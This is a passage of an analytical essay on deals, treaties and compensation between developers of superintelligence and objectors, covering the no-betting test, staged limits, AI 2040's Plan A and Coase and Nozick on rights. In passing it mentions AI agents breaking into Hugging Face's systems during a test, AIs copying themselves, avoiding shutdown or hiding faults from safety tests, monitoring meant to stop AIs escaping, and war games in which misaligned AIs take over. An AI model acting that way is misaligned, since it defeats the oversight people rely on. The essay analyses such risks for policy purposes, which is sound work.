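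The test has a loophole that matters for superintelligence. Gilboa and colleagues allow any shared belief, however far it is from what the parties think, because people who disagree may all be wrong. They acknowledge that a deal that fails the test can be made to pass by adding a possible future in which the deal brings everyone eternal bliss. Some enthusiasts expect roughly that from superintelligence, so anyone applying the test here would need to limit which beliefs count. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson raise the opposite worry, that the test may be too narrow for people who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. Many people feel that way about superintelligence.

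Other economists reject the whole approach. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences*, asks why society should stop two adults from betting when both know they merely disagree. He also doubts that anyone can separate beliefs from tastes, because a person who thinks a crash is likely may trade just like one who would need money more after a crash. But Duffie sets aside harm to outsiders, which he accepts would matter, so his defence covers Caplan's wagers but not a contract that lets a builder expose everyone to superintelligence. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is strongest when institutions manage other people's money, and governments bargaining over their citizens' lives have at least as much reason for care.

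Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, prove that a consistent regulator must allow every trade. They add two people to the oil example. Cai shares Ann's belief and will be nearly broke if oil is cheap, while Djal shares Bill's belief and will be nearly broke if it is expensive. Ann insures Cai, and Bill insures Djal. A regulator should allow both trades, since each is between people who agree, and should not object if someone submits them together. But everyone ends up with exactly what they would have had if Ann had bet against Bill, and Cai and Djal had insured each other. If the regulator must also allow either half of an approved package on its own, it has to allow the bet.

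The no-betting test avoids this conclusion. The combined package fails the test because Ann and Bill still need opposite beliefs, even though they never trade with each other. However, a government that applied the test to a large treaty might reject a package of separate deals that it would have approved one at a time.

Forecasts may also differ because the parties have seen different evidence. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds mostly black balls, see only their own, and put it back. Both are asked whether the number of white balls drawn is even, and both say probably not. Someone who hears both answers can work out that each drew a white ball, because a person who drew a black one would have expected no white balls and so would have said probably yes. The number is therefore two, which is even, so both were wrong. A developer that has seen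 internal results may likewise know more about a coming test than an objector does, and its eagerness to bet on a pass is itself evidence. If the two compared what they knew before signing, they might disagree less and so have less to bet on.

### Deals between people who agree about the odds

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes contingent deals that depend on people needing resources more in some futures than in others. The parties have to sign before they know which future they will get. Mongin's objection does not apply to these deals because they do not depend on different forecasts.

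One kind depends on how large future wealth will be. Annie and Bob agree that there is an even chance of a boom, after which each would own 100 units of resources, and that otherwise each would own 10. Annie cares only about her average, but Bob fears being poor. He promises her 30 units if the boom comes, and she promises him 8 if it doesn't. Her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob ends up with 70 or 18, a gamble he values as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, compared with 31.6 for his original gamble. A developer could offer a similar deal to a country that consented to superintelligence for the sake of growth, in which the country would accept a smaller share of any boom in return for a guaranteed minimum.

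The essay also describes deals that depend on the answers to moral questions. Ava and Ben agree that a certain theory has a 10 per cent chance of proving correct, in which case each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good. Ava wants to do as much good as possible, whereas Ben values resources the same either way. Each starts with 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all of his units if the theory is correct, and Ava agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holdings rise only from 50 to 50.4, but the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. Trading with one equally rich partner can at most roughly double her impact. Even in a large market, the 10 per cent chance limits the increase to about tenfold, however much good each unit could do under the theory.

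Someone has to decide whether the theory is correct, and Forethought suggests using an AI model from a developer that both parties roughly trust. The parties would agree in advance on the date, the wording of the question and tests of the model's fairness and rigour. The model could rule for either party or cancel the deal. It would have no personal ties to them, and they might find its biases easier to check than a human judge's. This could suit Ava and Ben. But some people oppose superintelligence because nobody can make AI reliably do what its developers intend, and they would be much harder to persuade to let a powerful AI decide whether the contract's terms had been met.

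People may also sign away a fortune before they understand its value. The essay cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich. The proposed safeguards include testing whether the parties understand the deal and capping how much of their future resources they can commit, perhaps at 10 per cent. The parties could also add a clause under which a later AI model would void the deal if it judged that someone had seriously misread the terms given what was knowable at the time, but not merely because someone had lost.

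A cap limits the damage however badly people judge, so it looks the sturdiest of these. Voiding clauses work for money and shares, which the parties can hand back, but cannot reverse the launch of superintelligence. Private deals also face a legal obstacle, because courts in most common-law countries will generally not enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that does not yet exist. (The essay's boldest proposal, that the United States and China fix their shares of future resources before either pulls ahead, depends mainly on whether both would honour it.)

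### Evidence that arrives in time

Caplan's bets settle once it is known whether the catastrophe happened, but a contract governing the building of superintelligence has to settle before launch, on evidence from weaker systems. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, made little difference to either group's forecasts.

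Even so, the researchers expected one of the top questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about progress in making AI do what its makers intend, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. A contract could require good results on both sets of questions.

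The contract can work even if the evidence does not bring the parties' forecasts together, as long as both accept in advance what will follow from each result. But weak evidence makes the result harder to accept. Suppose a safety test catches 60 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. After a pass, a pessimist who initially put the risk at 30 per cent would still put it at 16 per cent, yet would have to let the launch go ahead. After a failure, an optimist who started at 1 per cent would put the risk at only about 6 per cent, yet would have to abandon the project. If the test caught 99 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe ones, the pessimist's estimate would fall to 0.4 per cent after a pass, and the optimist's would rise to 50 per cent after a failure. Better tests would therefore make it easier for both sides to sign the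 contract and abide by it.

The parties might instead agree to trust whichever side has forecast better so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives little support for doing so. By mid-2025, 38 questions from a 2022 tournament had resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and specialists 24.6 per cent. But across all 38 questions, the more accurate forecasters did not differ consistently from the less accurate ones in their views about existential risk.

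The parties may also disagree about what an event shows. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test in 2026, an objector could have said that the AI had escaped control, and a developer could have blamed the design of the test. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which one of the bettors is the judge. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that AI has transformed the world economy in one of several listed ways by the end of 2044. Even for $5,000, Karnofsky has to trust Caplan a good deal. A company with trillions of dollars at stake would want an outside judge, and so would its opponents. The opponents would also need the contract to treat a refusal to show the judge test results as a failure.

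Outside judges can still disagree with one another. Suppose both parties think there is a 40 per cent chance that the judges will split. If the contract lets the builder proceed unless the judges find danger, the builder wins whenever they split. If the builder must wait until the judges certify safety, the objector wins those cases. The parties therefore have to bargain over the burden of proof, and they can't use different forecasts to reach a deal, because they agree on the 40 per cent. Cancelling a private wager when the judges split is neutral, since both sides keep their money, but cancelling a contract over superintelligence would return the parties to their fallbacks, and in December 2026 that meant the builder could carry on.

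## Staged and conditional development

When a contract depends on one test, a single wrong result can decide the outcome. The parties can lower the stakes of each test by splitting the decision into steps. They agree on a limit for now, test the technology after a set time, and then either raise the limit or prolong the halt.

Repeated testing can partly make up for a weak test. In the previous section, a pessimist who began at a 30 per cent risk still put it at 16 per cent after a pass on the weaker safety test. If the developer also passes at a second and a third stage, the pessimist's estimate falls to about 8 and then 4 per cent. The drawback for the optimist is that more tests mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a safe system 10 per cent of the time, that system has a 27 per cent chance of failing at least one of the three. A staged agreement therefore works better if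 a failure leads to a longer halt rather than ending the project for good. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, but an AI that can hide its faults from one test may hide them from all three. The system at the third stage will also be more capable than the one that passed the first.

### Writing the condition

An agreement to limit AI development can include *relaxation conditions*, which loosen the limits when met. Finke (2026) examines what these conditions should require in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke imagines an agreement in which China and NATO members cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Each time developers or governments meet a condition, the cap rises, until it is so high that the agreement has in effect ended. The cap would slow AI development without stopping it, because developers would keep improving their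 data and algorithms. Finke also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's computers, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke looked for models in eight existing treaties. Four limit nuclear weapons or the defences against them: START, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The others are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None sets criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mostly provide for a state that wants to leave early. Under START, either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave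 the ABM Treaty in 2002 so that it could build missile defences. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still don't accept the withdrawal as valid.

The ozone treaties come closest to a staged agreement. In 1985 governments promised little more than research, and two years later they set binding limits in Montreal. No country that ratified either agreement has left. Finke would follow the same sequence, except that limits would apply from the start, because AI is advancing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

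Finke grades seven kinds of condition on four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop, even when companies work hard to satisfy it. Verifiability is how easily all sides can tell whether someone has met it. Sovereignty is how free it leaves governments to change their minds, and precedent is whether similar clauses have worked before.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
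|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

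A time limit expires whether or not the danger has passed, and developers who expect it to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race. Several years without a serious AI incident would be only weak evidence of safety, because the systems the agreement forbids might behave differently. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. If relaxing the limits requires a global project that includes a particular country, that country can keep them in place by staying out.

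Preparedness, which Finke uses to mean both safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only kind of condition with a high grade for accuracy. But someone has to turn it into a test. Finke discusses asking a council of experts to estimate the risk, requiring mathematical proof that a system is safe, requiring a full explanation of its outputs, and paying people to attack it, but finds none of these sufficient. In one trial of a safeguard, no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of attempts, so the system would have met a condition based on that result. But when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

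Finke therefore recommends that states accept limits now and agree later on the conditions for relaxing them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider bought enough chips to catch up. If no outsider could buy that many chips, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

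The default after five years affects the bargain more than the number of years does. In the earlier example, conditional development was worth 80 to the builder and 70 to the objector. If the limits lapse unless new terms are agreed, the fallback is the contest between the two, and the objector pays the builder 5. If the limits instead stay until every party agrees to lift them, which is roughly what international law requires when a treaty has no exit clause, the fallback is an endless halt. If both parties regard that as equivalent to never building, the fallback is worth 0 to the builder and 100 to the objector, and the builder has to pay the objector 55. Finke's draft opens with a restriction, but the restriction has an expiry date, which favours the states that want to build.

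### Three other sets of conditions

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would lift its proposed prohibition on developing superintelligence only once scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The statement does not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met, or how much agreement or support would be enough. People who expect the ban to last ten years and people who expect it to be permanent could therefore both sign. This vagueness probably helped the statement attract tens of thousands of signatures, but governments could not enforce the prohibition as written.

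*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a draft treaty. Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. The halt might last decades. Finke quotes three conditions for ending or loosening it, none of which gives the public a say: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious global AI project under international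 monitoring.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop development. Developers could train models above a threshold of computing power if they accepted strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the companies' security and management, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. If experts split evenly on whether a system is safe, work on it would probably continue under this treaty, whereas it would stay banned under the Statement or the Scher draft. This makes the treaty easier for builders to accept, but objectors would have to rely heavily on the auditors.

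### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, is the most complete draft of a staged settlement. In its recommended course, Plan A, a 2029 deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments start by accounting for their AI chips. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, argues that this is feasible because only a few companies design and make the chips, and most existing ones are in data centres too large to hide. The scenario estimates that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of them. The chips would then go to sites where each country can audit the other.

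New training runs stop for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. From 2030, companies train new models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts, companies pause again and set vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Guards, constant monitoring and slow data connections are meant to prevent the AIs from escaping, even if some try to. Superintelligence follows once researchers have solved alignment, and the pause can continue indefinitely until then.

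In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, ranks slower progress as the most important element of his plan and research transparency as the second. Companies would publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, but would keep customers' conversations private and would not release the models themselves. Kokotajlo expects this openness to improve safety research and make it harder for a chief executive or president to build hidden loyalties into an AI. It would also let dozens of companies in several countries catch up, so no single one could dominate.

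A reader replying to *AI 2040* warned that openness also carries a risk, because researchers who communicate freely may discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that limits on large data centres no longer prevent disaster. Scher and colleagues would ban that kind of research, whereas Plan A would have companies publish it, at least until governments agreed to prohibit a particular technique.

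Plan A also covers what happens if the deal collapses. After several years, both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed, so a renewed race would go much faster. To prepare for this, the United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its new ones in a country such as Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. The chips might also need regular permission messages from the other side to keep running. Plan A calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

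The largest change for ordinary people would be to work. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. Everyone receives a citizens' dividend, which Alexander says starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The dividend grows this quickly because it is tied to the production of computing power. Foreigners get less than Americans. Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run, and sees the gap as a concession to what American politics would allow. Nobody could promise such sums today, since they depend on an economy that roughly doubles every year.

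### The authors' odds

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A, but its authors don't expect it to happen. At first they individually gave it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. A later summary from 80,000 Hours puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Timewell's *AI 2040 Forecast Explained* reports that the authors consider an unrestrained race the most likely path, at 25 to 50 per cent.

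Even with Plan A in place, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent. Combining this with the estimated chance of adoption gives a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe under it. He still prefers it to the alternatives he has examined, because he thinks that under present conditions AI is more likely than not to turn on people. His main worry is that regulators would approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the first years, when they had the least experience. His second is that the deal would collapse.

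The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with an informal US–China deal, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the players restricted computing power without requiring transparency, and alignment research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. War games can reveal mistakes in a plan, but they can't show how likely it is to succeed, because the organisers write the rules and the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

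### Who settles disputes

Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies and complains when it dislikes what others allow. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, make threats and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

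*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, argues that this deal is incomplete. International agreements usually narrow what countries can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Plan A sets out no definite steps between a failed phone call and the destruction of both countries' data centres. The critic doubts that governments would accept such exposure without first knowing how they would settle disputes. The critic also doesn't think the omission is accidental, because a tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

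Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to propose and thought they had chosen well. He invited better suggestions and argued that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. He told 80,000 Hours that he hopes the arguments will develop into a more formal process run by technical experts. His model is the constant negotiation between American and Soviet staff during the Second World War, which took place even though they didn't trust each other.

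The critic still objected that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but warnings of dangerous AI would come from experts who often disagree. A government might also destroy data centres for some other reason. For instance, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' supply.

Kokotajlo's answer works as a comparison with today, when governments also shout at each other but can see much less of what the other is doing. It does less to explain why they would sign. Every dispute under Plan A would be a new negotiation, with data centres destroyed if it failed, so the country better able to withstand that loss would have more bargaining power. Finke's proposal has the opposite weakness. It provides an organisation and deadlines for agreeing on conditions but hardly any means of enforcing them. Countries under Plan A could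 use that organisation to settle disputes, although two equal parties would still need a way to break a tie.

### Whether China and the United States would want it

Kokotajlo believes that Chinese leaders currently see little need for a deal, because they don't take loss of control very seriously and expect their position to improve with time. He expects them to reconsider if they conclude that America's advantage in computing power will keep them behind. The online critic, who is less sure that China will stay behind, puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else. Kokotajlo concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but says the United States would have more.

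His point holds only if both countries know who is ahead. If the United States is counting on its lead and China on its manufacturing capacity, each may expect to win, and then no division of the gains will satisfy both. China may also be competing for something else. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes China as treating AI as a means rather than an end, with leading developers who give human-level AI a less central place in their plans. A government with those priorities would gain little from a promise to call off the race to superintelligence.

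Friedman objects that shared danger does not settle how the two countries would divide power. Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that protected a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to inspections of sites linked to the military. An American president could not simply order such a deal, because private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate must approve formal treaties.

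Kokotajlo responds to such doubts by arguing that even the leader of a race has reasons to stop it. A president may lose a struggle with a company's chief executive over who commands the AI, and rivals who fear defeat may start a war. He also thinks that what is politically possible changes quickly. The Trump administration opposed nearly all AI regulation but then used export controls to halt the release of an Anthropic model.

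In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo now regrets that the scenario contains so little serious domestic regulation before the deal with China. A government that has already restrained its own companies makes a more believable offer to a rival, and it gets some protection even if talks fail. Friedman also favours smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centres and partial relief from export controls. Both men are in effect proposing that the agreement, like the technology, proceed in stages. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders may achieve only "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can test models, set thresholds and follow up. So far, the hotline of September 2026 provides only a channel.

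### What each position gains and loses

People who want superintelligence soon would wait about ten years longer for it under Plan A, but they would still get much of what they want from it, because expert-level AI cures diseases and multiplies incomes from the mid-2030s. The earlier estimate of 60 million deaths for each year of waiting would then be too high, since much of medicine would not have to wait for superintelligence. The surplus in Plan A comes largely from getting these benefits without superintelligence, and it disappears if AI that falls short of superintelligence turns out to be either much less useful or nearly as dangerous. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, finds the whole scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be anywhere near omnipotent. In his view, the restrictions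 would have drawbacks and no benefits.

Plan A would give developers who already accept conditions a slowdown that also applies to their rivals, but they would have to give up their trade secrets. That would be hard for Amodei to accept because he wants to keep the American lead, and the plan would leave the United States ahead in computing power but give up its lead in methods.

Governments that want joint control would gain data centres, access to advanced AI and a share of the wealth, but they would have much less influence over the decisions. Alexander describes them as observers who sort of vote but don't really. The council in Scher and colleagues' treaty also begins with only the United States and China, although it can expand.

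Objectors would get ten years of delay and a public record of what researchers learn in that time. People who object only to the danger of extinction could regard that as a large gain. But it would not satisfy those who want human life to stay much as it is, because 92 per cent of Americans in the scenario are out of paid work by 2037. Kokotajlo says many readers found the scenario's transhumanist ending disturbing.

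Some objectors fear governments more than AI. The online critic points out that officials could read most of what people ask AI to do, because Plan A strictly limits how much computing power may run without keeping records. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work if a much larger share ran without records. He also argued that surveillance would be worse if a few companies raced in secret.

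### Whether each stage builds momentum for the next

A party that agrees to one more step may find it harder to refuse the next, partly for technical reasons. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that computing power and banned techniques would accumulate during the deal. If the deal failed, a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by using everything it had forbidden, and more companies and countries would be able to join the race. Davidson thinks this matters little to someone who considers extinction almost certain, but a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and doubts that AI would improve itself explosively without the extra chips.

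Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that cutting computing power to a tenth would make an AI-driven burst of progress about six times slower. If the same ratio holds in reverse, ten times the computing power would compress a year of progress into about two months, and a hundred times would compress it into about ten days. Kokotajlo expects the stock of computing power to grow by something in that range. Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to solve the problem, so the plan's safety depends on each government being willing to carry out the threat. Larsen suggests limiting the chips instead, which would be easier to enforce. But in the war games, players who relied on computing limits alone learned too little about alignment before the limits were lifted.

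Political pressure would also favour moving to the next stage. People living on a dividend tied to computing power would benefit from more of it, and companies that had built data centres for the next stage would lobby to open them. The authors also have reasons to hurry. Alexander warns that treaties decay, that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might succeed after a decade or so, and that better hardware will eventually put dangerous AI within reach of small laboratories. Friedman cites the authors' own estimate of a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and the deal would have a 27 per cent chance of lasting 20 years intact. An indefinite pause may therefore be hard to maintain.

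The ozone treaties suggest that momentum can also favour restriction, since their first stage led to tighter limits. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group behind the treaty by Scher and colleagues, hopes for something similar with AI. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying he doubts Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. Objectors can make a shutdown more likely by insisting that each stage end in a halt unless the parties vote to continue. If the next stage starts automatically, people who want to stop will have to organise against an industry that has just grown larger.

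### Whether a condition nobody can meet is a ban

Builders have the opposite worry, that an objector who can't win a ban will ask for a condition that amounts to one. Suppose building stays forbidden until someone meets the condition. On the earlier figures, the builder gets 80 if that happens and 0 if it never does, and could expect 60 from fighting instead. Without side payments, the builder should sign only if the chance of meeting the condition is above 75 per cent. If the builder's chance of winning the fight falls to 30 per cent, a 38 per cent chance of meeting the condition is enough. A weak builder may therefore accept a demanding condition that a strong one would reject as a ban.

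Larsen lists several events that might end an indefinite halt, including progress in alignment, reliable lie detectors, more intelligent humans and the ability to copy human minds into computers. Researchers might make measurable progress on alignment and lie detection within a decade. A company told to wait until someone can copy a human mind would reasonably treat the halt as permanent.

Alignment is harder to judge, because the restrictions affect whether anyone can solve it. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion fast and trustworthy AI researchers might manage it in a few years. If he is right, the Scher draft would make its first condition much harder to meet, because it would stop AI development well before AI reached that level. Soares expects people who rely on AI for this research to converge on wrong answers. In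 that case, Plan A's condition would be easier to meet, but people could also more easily think it had been met when it hadn't. There is little direct evidence for either view, because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence.

The Statement also makes public support a condition for lifting the ban. Better evidence could produce a scientific consensus, but it would not win over people who oppose superintelligence however safe it is. If there are enough of them, they could block development permanently. They may be entitled to that veto, but a builder who signs should know that safety research alone won't lift the ban.

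An expiry date, such as Finke's five years, is the simplest safeguard against a condition that can never be met. But the objector would then lose the protection of the limits even if the danger remained. Finke also suggests letting a designated group of signatories approve the next phase if unanimity looks unlikely. This would prevent a single state from using a strict condition to impose a permanent ban, but a state outside the group might have to accept a launch it had voted against.

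## Compensating people who are put at risk

A state that must accept a launch it voted against might reasonably ask for payment. People whose governments voted in favour might reasonably ask too, since superintelligence would endanger them just as much. Whether the builder owes them anything depends on whether the right to decide on a launch belongs to the builder or to the people exposed to the danger.

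### Who holds the right

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argues that protecting one party from harm also harms the other. Protecting a factory's neighbours from smoke, for example, harms the factory's owner. Suppose a rancher's third steer would trample an extra $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the steer is worth keeping only if it earns more than $3 after its other costs. If the rancher doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the steer's removal. Keeping the steer then means turning down as much as $3, so the rancher makes the same decision. The law therefore affects who pays, but not the size of the herd.

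The builder and the objector in the earlier example followed this pattern. They agreed on conditional development whatever the builder's chance of winning, and that chance affected only the payment.

Coase assumes here that bargaining costs nothing, which he calls very unrealistic. The parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If that costs more than they would gain from the deal, the right stays with whoever had it first. The costs would plainly exceed the gains for a builder seeking the individual consent of 8.2 billion people.

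What people will pay for a right also depends on how rich they are, as Calabresi and Melamed (1972) point out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Someone with savings of $5,000 and no credit can't pay more than $5,000 to avoid a 10 per cent risk of death, but might refuse $1 million to accept it. If imposing that risk is worth $50,000 to a builder, the builder will go ahead if it has the right to impose the risk and stop if the other person has the right to refuse it, even if bargaining is free.

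Calabresi and Melamed also distinguish three ways the law can protect a right. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, others may override the right if they pay a price that a court or another public body sets. If the right is *inalienable*, its holder can't sell it.

Under a property rule, a country that objects to superintelligence could veto it, and the builder would have to improve its offer until the government agreed. Under a liability rule, the builder could launch over the government's objection and pay what an international tribunal decided the risk was worth. If the safety of citizens were inalienable, the government could not sell its consent even if it wanted to. As of December 2026, no treaty gives an objecting country any of these protections. Calabresi and Melamed write that when nobody assigns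 a right, the result is "might makes right".

Governments use liability rules largely because property rules encourage people to hold out. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a park. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, so the park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million. But if enough owners demand more than $10,000 in the hope of sharing the $2 million difference, there will be no park. The town can avoid this by taking the land at a fixed price, though it may then underpay an owner so attached to a plot that they would honestly accept no less than $12,000.

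The same reasoning explains why accident victims can claim damages but can't veto the risk beforehand. Drivers can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might injure. A builder of superintelligence has less excuse for not negotiating, because it could deal with the world's roughly 200 governments. One government could still block a deal that all the others accept, which is an argument for a liability rule. But under that rule, a tribunal would have to put a price on a people's survival. Where no acceptable measure of a harm exists, Calabresi and Melamed think the state must either ignore the harm or forbid the sale.

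### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Governments often approve projects without compensating the losers. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. The extra storey passes this test because it is worth £30,000 to the homeowner and does £10,000 of harm to the neighbour. It is a Pareto improvement only if the neighbour receives at least £10,000.

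The usual defence of the test can't reassure people about a project that could kill them. The defence is that a government approves thousands of projects, so people who lose from one will probably gain from others. That may be true of projects like bypasses, but people killed by a project can't gain from later ones.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that if society allows airport noise because travellers gain more than the neighbours lose, the travellers should compensate the neighbours. Full compensation leaves people no worse off than if nobody had harmed them, but Nozick thinks even this can be unfair. Suppose a homeowner gains £30,000 from building something that costs a neighbour £10,000. If the homeowner may build after paying the neighbour exactly £10,000, the homeowner keeps the whole surplus of £20,000. Nozick contrasts full compensation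 with "market compensation", the price the two would have negotiated beforehand, which is usually higher.

Payment also does little about fear. Someone who hears that a stranger slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the stranger lucky. But if you told the same person that you might break their arm next month and would pay them $2,000 if you did, they would probably spend the month afraid. People who are afraid but escape injury get nothing. Nozick concludes that society may forbid acts that people would fear even if they were sure of full compensation.

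Compensation is harder to settle for risky acts because they may not hurt anyone. Society could ban them, allow them if whoever takes the risk pays the people who get hurt, or allow them if that person pays everyone exposed to the risk. Nozick suggests that paying everyone exposed may be the best option when the harm is death, if nothing can compensate the dead. He also considers a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people allow one another to impose ordinary risks, since everyone benefits from being free to do so. That arrangement doesn't fit superintelligence well, because a few companies would impose the risk and most people have no comparable risk to impose in return.

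Nozick's argument also affects whether objectors owe builders anything for holding back. He thinks people should sometimes compensate those they restrict for safety, such as a driver with epilepsy who might never have had an accident. But he thinks a factory's neighbours owe the manufacturer nothing if they stop it from using an efficient but very risky process. A builder of superintelligence looks more like the manufacturer than the driver. If so, objectors wouldn't owe a builder compensation for waiting, though they might still pay because they lack the power to make it wait.

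Many libertarians deny that payment can make up for a lack of consent. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes Randy Barnett's reply that people give up their rights only by consenting, and Murray Rothbard's warning that once risk justifies force, "the sky is the limit". By Barnett's standard, a builder of superintelligence who paid everyone on Earth $1 million would still wrong each person who had said no.

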